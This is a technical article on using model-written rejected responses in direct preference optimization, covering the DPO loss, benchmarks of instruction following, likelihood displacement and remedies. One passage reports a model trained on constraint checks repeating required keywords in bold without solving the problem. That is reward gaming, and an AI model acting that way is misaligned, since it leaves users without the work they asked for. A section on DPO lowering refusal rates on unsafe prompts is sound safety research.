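# Synthetic rejected responses for direct preference optimization, and their effect on instruction following

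## Preference pairs, direct preference optimization and tests of instruction following

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, and training should favour the one marked as better, the chosen response, over the other, the rejected response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method with pairs judged by human labellers in mind. Many later datasets contain no human judgements. Their builders use existing good answers as the chosen responses and have a language model produce the rejected ones. A rejected response produced by a language model is a synthetic negative, whether the model wrote badly on purpose, made a mistake or was weaker than the source of the good answer.

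### From a good answer to a preference pair

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, print a prompt that asks who built the first artificial ice rink. The answer must give name, location and year under numbered keys and stay below 487 words. They also print a correct response: "(1) Name: John Gamgee (2) Location: London, England (3) Year: 1876". Prompt and response together would make one ordinary training example. Suppose now that a smaller model gets the same prompt and writes a single sentence, "John Gamgee built it in London." The sentence is true, but it lacks the year and the numbered keys. Set beside the good answer, it completes a preference pair:

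| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Who built the first artificial ice rink? (name, location and year as numbered keys; under 487 words) |
| Chosen | (1) Name: John Gamgee (2) Location: London, England (3) Year: 1876 |
| Rejected | John Gamgee built it in London. |

Published datasets have much the same format. Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, for example, has 12,859 rows with four fields: system (standing instructions to the model), question, chosen and rejected. The software company Argilla uses this dataset in a tutorial on cleaning preference data.

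Developers build pairs this way mostly to reduce cost. In the original DPO recipe, a model writes two responses to every prompt and a person chooses between them, so each pair requires a human judgement. Good answers already exist in bulk in the datasets that developers use to first teach models to follow instructions. Once a strong model can write such answers, the human comparison is the expensive part. Rafailov and colleagues wrote in 2023 that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, but that holds only as long as experts have to write the demonstrations.

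The saving makes the label less reliable, because nobody has compared the two responses. The builder assumes that the good answer is the better one, so the label is wrong if the small model writes something better. The meaning of "chosen" also changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) points out that the chosen answer in human preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown. When a dataset starts from good answers, there is some reason to think the chosen answer is good in itself, and the main concern is the rejected one.

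A rejected response does not have to be bad in itself. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asks for a Chinese answer in exactly two bullet points, and a model that replies with three bullets of fluent, accurate Chinese. The reply is rejected for that prompt but might well be preferred if the prompt asked for three bullets.

### Supervised fine-tuning needs only the good answer

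Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum, and training lowers the loss by making each next token of the given text more probable.

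This formula makes any response it is given more probable, so a developer has to discard bad answers such as the one-sentence ice-rink answer. Flipping the sign for bad answers would make them less probable, but a log-probability has no lower limit. Training could keep reducing the loss by driving the bad answer's probability towards zero, and nothing in the loss determines where the freed probability should go. Rafailov and colleagues tried a related update, which raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other without the weight that DPO gives each pair, and found that it can cause the model to degenerate.

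SFT indirectly lowers the combined probability of other responses, since the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. But it doesn't target specific bad responses. A near miss that shares most of its wording with the good answer can become more probable along with it, even though a developer would like the model to stop producing such responses.

### The DPO loss

DPO uses both sides of the pair. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single pair, which training averages over the dataset, is

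$$\ell(x,y_c,y_r) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)\,]\big)$$

where $h_\theta$ compares the model in training with its starting point:

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, the only thing in the formula that changes.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model against which DPO measures change. Usually it is the model as SFT left it.
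- $\beta$ (beta) controls how strongly the loss holds the trained model to the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability.

The log-ratio $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability before training, so it measures how much training has changed that probability. The margin is β times the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios. The loss is small when the chosen response has gained much more probability relative to its starting value than the rejected one has, and large when the rejected response has gained more.

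The formula comes from two older ideas. One is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which, in the words of the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, "turns comparisons into scores". It supposes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards. The other is the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model should earn a high reward without drifting far from where it began:

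$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the KL divergence, measures how different the model's distribution over responses has become from the reference model's. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference, and it carries over into the DPO loss.

Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on training with human feedback, gets from here to the loss in four steps. First he solves the objective for its best policy, meaning the best distribution over responses:

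$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This is the reference model with every response reweighted by its reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one, and since it runs over every possible response to the prompt, nobody can compute it. Next he rearranges the equation so that the reward stands alone:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

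He then puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between the two rewards. Because both responses answer the same prompt, the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, leaving a probability written only in terms of the two models. Minimizing the DPO loss finds the parameters that make the recorded preferences most likely under this probability. Training requires neither a separate reward model nor sampling new responses.

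This derivation assumes that the labels follow Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the standard recipe draws both responses from the SFT model. When the original SFT model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a reference model on the chosen responses, to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the model that produced the data. A dataset that pairs curated answers with another model's mistakes meets neither condition. The loss can still be computed, but the argument that it recovers the best policy for some underlying human reward no longer applies directly. Other preference data can have the same problem. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who receive a preference dataset often cannot check whether it fits the Bradley–Terry assumption.

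### One pair by hand

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected response −50. These are ordinary values for responses of about forty tokens, with an average log-probability of about −1 per token. At the start of training the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69.

After some training, the chosen response stands at −40 and the rejected one at −55. The log-ratios are

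- chosen: −40 − (−42) = 2
- rejected: −55 − (−50) = −5

and the difference is 7. With β = 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues use, the scaled margin is 0.7. The model now implies a probability of σ(0.7) ≈ 0.67 that the chosen response wins, and the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.40.

Five of the seven units of improvement came from the rejected response becoming less probable. The loss does not distinguish this from the chosen response becoming more probable. If the chosen response had fallen to −44 and the rejected one to −59, the improvement would still be 7, the scaled margin 0.7 and the loss 0.40, but the SFT loss on the chosen response would have risen. This is called likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less probable while its lead over the rejected one grows.

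The example also shows why a large β keeps the model close to the reference. With β = 1, the same movement gives a margin of 7 and a loss of about 0.001, so training can barely reduce the loss on this pair any further. With β = 0.1, training can still reduce the loss considerably, so the model keeps moving away from the reference.

### How the tests score instruction following

In the literature on synthetic rejected responses, "instruction following" refers to two different measurements: whether a response meets each requirement in the prompt, and which of two responses a judge prefers overall.

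IFEval, a benchmark from Zhou and colleagues, is the standard test of whether a model meets requirements. Its 541 prompts use only verifiable constraints, which a short program can check. There are 25 types, such as a word limit, a given number of bullet points, a forbidden word, no commas, or all lower case. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of constraints that the model satisfies, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it satisfies every constraint. A response that meets two of three constraints therefore scores two thirds on the first measure and zero on the second.

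Each accuracy has a strict and a loose form. The loose form also checks versions of the response with the markdown symbols, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, and passes the response if any version passes. This allows an answer to pass if its only fault is an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:". An answer that is too long can also wrongly pass if removing its first line brings it within the length limit.

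These four numbers can differ by several points. GPT-4's responses from late 2023 scored 76.89% on the strictest measure (prompt-level, strict) and 85.37% on the most lenient. Papers also differ in which of them they report. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports the two strict accuracies, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four. A gain of two or three points in one paper therefore means little when compared with a score from another.

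IFEval also leaves many instructions unchecked. In the ice-rink prompt, it checks only the word limit. Both responses in the preference pair above pass, and so would a response that made false claims about the rink. A pair can therefore teach a model a real difference in compliance that IFEval does not measure.

A further weakness of IFEval is that its list of 25 constraint types is short and public. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that most models overfit to these types, noting that developers generate training data from them and that models with as few as two billion parameters score above 80%. Their replacement, IFBench, adds 58 new constraint types, such as "Maintain a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences," to 300 prompts from held-out user conversations. Like IFEval, it has strict and loose scoring. When IFBench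 appeared in July 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Small models still score much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with four billion parameters, averaged 87.18 on IFEval and 33.63 on IFBench. If a training method raises a model's IFEval score and leaves its IFBench score unchanged, the most likely explanation is that the model has learned to satisfy IFEval's particular constraint types.

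FollowBench covers requirements that no simple program can check. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, start from a plain question, such as how the US states got their names, and add one constraint at a time: answer in the style of Shakespeare, then with a touch of humour, and so on up to five. The benchmark has 820 instructions. Rules settle the closed-ended ones, and an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess responses, settles the rest. Three scores come out:

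- the hard satisfaction rate, the share of instructions with every constraint met;
- the soft satisfaction rate, the share of individual constraints met;
- the number of consistent satisfaction levels, which counts how many levels in a row a model clears, starting from the first.

GPT-4 passed 3.3 levels on average in the original FollowBench evaluation. The judge, also a version of GPT-4, agreed with human experts in 88% of a sample of 100 cases, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The 88% figure applies only to that judge, and later papers use others. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, for example, uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini. FollowBench scores are therefore safest to compare within a single paper.

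*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends IFEval to 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages, with a new constraint at every turn. A conversation passes only if the model has followed every instruction from the first turn to the current one. The reported score is the average of strict and loose accuracy, each measured per instruction and per conversation. All 14 models in the original evaluation got worse as the conversation went on; the score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 0.877 at the first turn to 0.707 at the third. Part of the drop came from models no longer following instructions they had followed a turn earlier, which single-turn tests cannot detect.

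Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 measures overall preference. It has 805 instructions like those users typed into an early chatbot's web demo. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to each instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that response length badly distorted scores on the uncorrected benchmark. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its score from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate at equal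 length. With this correction, the same two requests produced scores of 51.6% and 41.9%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

### A preferred answer is not always a compliant one

The correction deals with length and leaves everything else that enters a preference mixed together: helpfulness, tone, format, taste. A gain on AlpacaEval 2 may contain no gain in compliance, and the two can even move in opposite directions. Pyatkin and colleagues followed an open model with eight billion parameters, Tülu 3, through SFT and DPO, and then trained the DPO version further with reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for passing constraint checks:

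| Stage of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After reinforcement learning on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

DPO raised all three scores. The last stage raised both constraint scores but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points. In one published example of this trade-off, the prompt posed a pricing problem about a flower shop and required certain keywords. The model repeated the keywords in bold without solving the problem.

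A model can also score higher on answer quality without following instructions better. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the open model WizardLM-13B beat GPT-3.5 on an earlier version of AlpacaEval, 89.2 to 86.3, but cleared only 2.2 levels of FollowBench, compared with 2.9 for GPT-3.5. More recently, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* found that training on a smaller, better subset of SFT data improved scores for answer quality but not for IFEval, which were highest with the full dataset. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) tried using an existing set of preference pairs as labelled examples of obeyed and disobeyed instructions, and found it unreliable because "preference does not indicate instruction following".

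When a paper on synthetic rejected responses reports only a higher win rate, it has shown that a judge prefers the new responses. A separate test of constraints is needed to show whether the model now follows an instruction such as "use two bullet points".

### Two questions for the evidence

We need evidence to answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether DPO with synthetic rejected responses improves instruction following more than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the good responses alone. The second is whether the rejected responses are the reason for any such improvement.

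Even a clear gain over SFT would not show that the rejected responses caused it, because DPO also trains the model further on the chosen responses, with a different loss and often different settings. Pan and colleagues argue that DPO's performance depends mostly on the quality of the chosen responses. When they kept those fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, performance changed little. If that holds generally, much of the gain that papers attribute to well-made rejected responses comes from the chosen responses paired with them. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to vary the rejected responses while keeping the chosen ones the same, and it should give the SFT model a comparable amount of extra training on those chosen responses.

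## What a rejected response does during training

To interpret an experiment that varies the rejected responses, it helps to know what a rejected response does to a model. The answer lies in the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how each training step changes the model's parameters. For a single pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(u_c - u_r)$$

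where $m$ is the margin, β times the difference between the two log-ratios, and $u_c$ and $u_r$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so each term has a plain meaning:

- $u_c$ is the change that makes the chosen response more probable. SFT on the same response makes exactly this change, with a constant weight of 1.
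- $-u_r$ is the change that makes the rejected response less probable. SFT has no such term.
- $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals the probability, as the model currently implies it, that the rejected response is the better one.

The weight is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and small when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. At the start of training, the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. In the worked example above, the margin grew to 0.7, which lowers the weight to 0.33. A margin of −0.7 would have raised it to 0.67. At a margin of 5, the weight is 0.007, and the pair has about one seventy-fifth of its initial influence.

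A pair counts as correctly ranked here only if training has widened the gap between its two responses, because the margin measures change since the start of training. A reference model may already give the good answer a much higher log-probability than a clumsy synthetic negative, for example −42 against −200. Both log-ratios are still 0 at the first step, so the pair gets a weight of 0.5, the same as a pair that is hard for the model to rank. The weight shrinks only as training moves the two responses further apart. With β = 0.1, a margin of 5 requires the log-ratios to differ by 50. An obviously bad negative therefore keeps influencing the model for some time, even though the model was never likely to write it.

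### The policy that minimizes the loss

The gradient describes one step. Pan and colleagues work out where the steps would lead if training could reach the lowest possible loss. They write $\pi_w$ for the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ for the distribution of rejected ones ("w" and "l" stand for winner and loser). The best policy is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

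The reason is easiest to see with two responses, $a$ and $b$. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from their distributions, the dataset contains the pair "$a$ over $b$" with frequency $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$ and the pair "$b$ over $a$" with frequency $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The loss on these pairs is lowest when the model's implied probability that $a$ wins matches the share of pairs in which it does win. This requires

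$$\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,a) - h_\theta(x,b)\,] = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

and the formula above satisfies the condition for every two responses at once. Bradley–Terry preferences play no part in the argument.

Take a prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C. The good answers in the dataset are mostly A, and the negatives are mostly C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
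| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chosen responses | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rejected responses | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of chosen to rejected | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

With β = 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by the ratios gives 1.5, 0.3 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 1.84, gives the policy. With β = 0.5, the ratios are squared to 9, 1 and 0.04, which puts more of the probability on A. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the ratios are raised to the 10th power and A would receive more than 99.99% of the probability, though in practice training stops long before that.

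B appears equally often among the chosen and rejected responses, so the data give no reason to prefer or avoid it. It still loses probability because A gains so much. A makes up 60% of the chosen responses, and SFT on those responses alone would train the model to produce A exactly 60% of the time. DPO raises A well above 60% because it also uses the rejected responses. In principle, then, synthetic rejected responses can move a model beyond what it would learn by imitating the chosen ones.

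Pan and colleagues draw a more sceptical conclusion from the same formula. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in answers that rarely appear among the chosen responses, the ratios for good answers are nearly the same, and so is the resulting policy. On this account, rejected responses must be bad enough to separate good answers from bad ones, but making them even worse adds little.

The formula relies on two assumptions that fit synthetic data poorly. It assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, but a rejected response made by editing the chosen one depends on it completely. It also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses. In addition, curated answers and a weak model's mistakes may have no responses in common. The ratio is then infinite for every chosen response, zero for every rejected one, and undefined for anything else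 the model might write.

Responses outside the dataset matter most. Pan and colleagues derive that a gradient step doesn't change the probability of these responses, but the derivation assumes that each response's log-ratio can be adjusted separately. In a real network, all responses depend on the same parameters, and their probabilities must sum to one.

### When the chosen response loses probability too

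The earlier worked example showed that the DPO loss can be low despite likelihood displacement. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 3 and that of the rejected response falls by 10, the loss is again 0.40, but the model is about twenty times less likely to write the chosen response.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) explains why the loss permits this, using an example in which the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.4 and answers B and C 0.3 each. The only training pair has B as the chosen response and A as the rejected one. Training might end with A at 0.23, B at 0.47 and C still at 0.30, or it could end with A at 0.1, B at 0.2 and C at 0.7. The DPO loss is identical in both cases because B is twice as probable as A, but in the second case most of the probability goes to an answer that nobody evaluated. The derivation of DPO cancels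 $Z(x)$, the term that accounted for the total probability.

A long response has so little probability that losing all of it would free almost nothing. A log-probability of −42, for example, is a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. A fall in the chosen response's probability is a concern because similar responses also become less likely. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked paraphrases of the chosen responses during DPO and found that these lost probability faster than the chosen responses, which the upward term of the gradient acted on directly.

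The loss allows chosen responses to become less likely, but that does not explain why they do. Earlier work suggested several causes, including the SFT stage that usually precedes DPO. If SFT had made the reference model match the distribution of chosen responses perfectly, the average log-ratio of the trained model to the reference model over that distribution would equal minus a KL divergence, so it could never be positive. Any movement away from the reference model would then lower the average log-probability of chosen responses. But Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, also observed displacement in base models that had skipped SFT, so there must be another cause.

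### Similar pairs

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train three models to prefer one word to another, with a single prompt in each run. The prompts came from a dataset of statements that a model agrees or disagrees with. In every run, the probability of the chosen word fell, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes", a shift they call benign. When OLMo-1B, a smaller open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. They call this catastrophic because training on two answers that both meant no made the opposite answer more likely.

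Their explanation starts from how a model scores words. The model represents the text so far as a vector and stores another vector for each word in its vocabulary. A word's score is the inner product of its vector and the text vector. A DPO step moves the text vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words have similar vectors, the subtraction cancels what they share, and the remaining direction may point away from both.

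Invented vectors of two numbers make this concrete. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (1, 3) and "Yes" (1, −1). The difference "No" minus "Never" is (0, −2). Moving the text vector by that amount changes the score of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −6 and of "Yes" by +2. "No" has gained on "Never", as the pair demands, and "Yes" has overtaken both. (A real step also adjusts the word vectors, which works in favour of the chosen word.)

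For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

Here $H_c$ is the sum of the vectors that the model computes at each token of the chosen response, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score is high when $H_r$ points strongly in the same direction as $H_c$. The paper tested the score by sorting the pairs in two preference datasets by score and training models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of model-written responses with AI ratings, the ranking perfectly predicted how the probability of the chosen responses changed. It fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one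 text into the other, did not predict displacement, so how much wording two responses share doesn't show whether they are safe to pair.

In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. The vectors of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. Synthetic negatives that are longer than the chosen responses will therefore probably cause more displacement.

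The most serious case in the study concerned safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model itself and labelled refusals as better. In over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, so the data mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training prompts before DPO and only 33.4% afterwards. DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead, as did DPO on human-labelled pairs from a separate collection.

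It is less clear how far this applies to instruction following. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, and infer that displacement is often benign there. Many responses can satisfy a request for two bullet points, so probability lost by one good response has a fair chance of going to another. Displacement is more likely to do harm in tasks with few correct responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to lower performance in mathematics and reasoning, and points to the scarcity of correct responses as an explanation.

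### Pushing down an unlikely answer

Ren and Sutherland found a different problem, which arises when the rejected response is improbable to begin with. A model turns its scores for the next token into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Lowering the log-probability of token $j$ by a gradient step of size $s$ changes the score of token $i$ by

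$$\Delta z_i = s\,p_i \quad (i \neq j), \qquad \Delta z_j = s\,(p_j - 1)$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of token $i$. Every other token's score goes up in proportion to how probable the token already is. The most probable one therefore gains the most, and after the division by the total, less probable ones can lose.

Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. The table shows the result of a single step that lowers one of them, with $s = 1$, far larger than a normal step, so that the effect is visible:

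| Token | Before | After lowering D | After lowering B | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.877 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

A training step that lowers token D reduces its probability by 0.008 but raises A's by 0.103. More than nine tenths of A's gain comes from B and C, which the step did not target. Lowering B also raises A, but most of that gain comes from B itself. When the step lowers A, the model's most probable token, the probabilities of all the others rise.

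Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that the pushed-down class always loses probability and that the most probable of the remaining classes always gains. More of the other classes lose probability when the distribution is more peaked and when the pushed-down class is less probable. Language models usually have very peaked distributions, and SFT makes them more so.

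Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in language models by training small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracking many kinds of response. Chosen responses, rejected responses and paraphrases of both all lost probability. The lost probability had moved to the tokens that the model ranked highest at each position of the chosen text, whose total log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. A string of top-ranked tokens is not necessarily a good answer, and they suggest that this concentration may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

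The upward term for the chosen response counteracts some of this squeezing. At a position where both responses have the same preceding text, the two terms act on the same distribution and the parts proportional to $p_i$ cancel, which leaves a higher score for the chosen token and a lower one for the rejected token. Squeezing begins where the texts diverge. A rejected response that copies the chosen one up to a single late error should therefore cause less squeezing than an unrelated text, though such a pair may score high on CHES.

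Later work supports this. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows squeezing in Pythia-410M and adds that the probability of already unlikely responses falls disproportionately. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative". The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected part of the gradient remains disproportionately large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces squeezing to the rejected side, and counters it by changing the optimization method rather than the loss function.

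Ren and Sutherland tested their explanation by running SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, followed by ordinary DPO. The extra SFT makes the negatives probable before DPO pushes them down. They tried it on Qwen1.5-1.8B, with GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku as judges. Before DPO, the model trained on both kinds of response won 47% of comparisons with the normally trained one. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 and 60% according to Claude. These are preference judgements on one small model and don't test whether responses satisfy constraints, but the reversal is hard to explain if only the quality of the negatives matters.

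### Losses that protect the chosen response

Other remedies change the loss instead of the data. The simplest adds the SFT loss on the chosen responses, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the DPO loss. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out that the DPO gradient raises the chosen response with a strength of at most β, so with the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT term is at least ten times as strong. Its share grows as the DPO weight shrinks, and the model may then drift far from the reference model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) keeps an SFT term in a variant of DPO and finds little decline in the chosen responses, but it has no run without the term for comparison. Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term prevented the collapse in refusals, though filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate further.

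DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024 in a paper titled *Smaug*, instead penalizes the model when the chosen response falls below its starting probability:

$$\ell_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(m - \lambda\beta\,\max(0,\,-h_\theta(x,y_c))\big)$$

The coefficient λ scales the penalty. When the chosen response is at or above its starting probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. The penalty therefore discourages a fall in that probability but adds no incentive to raise it. Cho and colleagues object that the model can still minimize this loss by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero.

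Their own method, Bounded DPO, limits how much the model can gain from the rejected response. It replaces the rejected response's probability under the trained model with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r\mid x) = \tfrac12\,\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) + \tfrac12\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$$

The share of each model in the mixture is adjustable, and equal shares worked best. With equal shares, the mixture's probability for the rejected response cannot fall below half the reference model's, however improbable the trained model makes that response. Once the mixture reaches that floor, the loss can fall further only if the chosen response becomes more probable.

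The running example shows how the three losses differ. All of them start at 0.69, with β = 0.1, and λ is set to 5 for illustration:

| Change in log-probability | DPO | DPO-Positive | Bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen +2, rejected −5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Chosen 0, rejected −7 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Chosen −3, rejected −10 | 0.40 | 1.17 | 0.82 |

DPO does not distinguish the three outcomes. DPO-Positive separates the one with displacement from the other two. Bounded DPO also ranks those two, and its loss falls little for a model that has only learned to avoid the rejected response. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a dataset of one pair, the chosen response keeps at least half its starting probability if the bounded loss falls at every step, so its log-probability could not fall by 3.

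They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, averaging its four accuracies:

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen responses | 23.03 | not reported |
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 |

Bounded DPO scored highest at both model sizes, beating DPO by 1.9 and 1.6 points. DPO-Positive beat DPO on the small model and lost to it slightly on the large one. Each score comes from a single training run, and with 541 prompts the sampling error of prompt-level accuracy is close to two points. Protecting the chosen response probably helps a little, but we can't tell how much from these results. Instruction following can evidently improve despite displacement. Plain DPO scored 2.2 points more than SFT on the small model, even though Cho and colleagues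 saw both responses lose probability when they trained a model of that size with DPO on a small part of the same data.

### Bad and probable

In DPO, the probability of a synthetic rejected response under the model being trained matters as much as how bad the response is. If the model starts with a one in a thousand chance of making some mistake, eliminating it would improve at most one response in a thousand, while the training steps that make it less likely can also take probability from acceptable responses the model does use. Gibberish, answers in the wrong language and errors typical of a much weaker model may all be this improbable. If the model writes three bullet points in a third of the cases where the prompt asks for two, there is far more to gain from a rejected response with that fault.

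Rejected responses that the model is likely to write also carry a risk, because a mistake the model often makes tends to resemble its good answers. The refusal experiment used the model's own samples, which were all reasonably probable, and still went wrong because most pairs contained no difference that mattered. A useful rejected response is one that the model might well write and that differs from the good answer in the respect that training should change. A response can fail either condition and still look reasonable to a person reading the dataset.

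Checking both properties before training takes little compute. DPO already needs the reference model's log-probability for every response, and dividing it by the number of tokens makes responses of different lengths roughly comparable. If a negative averages −5 per token and good answers average −1, the negative is text the model would hardly ever produce. Computing the CHES score takes one more pass over the data. Neither number measures whether a negative is worse than the good answer, so a builder still has to verify the label separately.

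## Errors written on request

The most direct way to get a rejected response is to ask a language model for a worse answer. The idea goes back to contrastive prompting, which Yang, Klein and colleagues introduced in *RLCD* (2023). They gave a model each request twice, changing only a short description in parentheses, such as from "harmless" to "harmful". They labeled the response to the "harmless" prompt as preferred without comparing the two.

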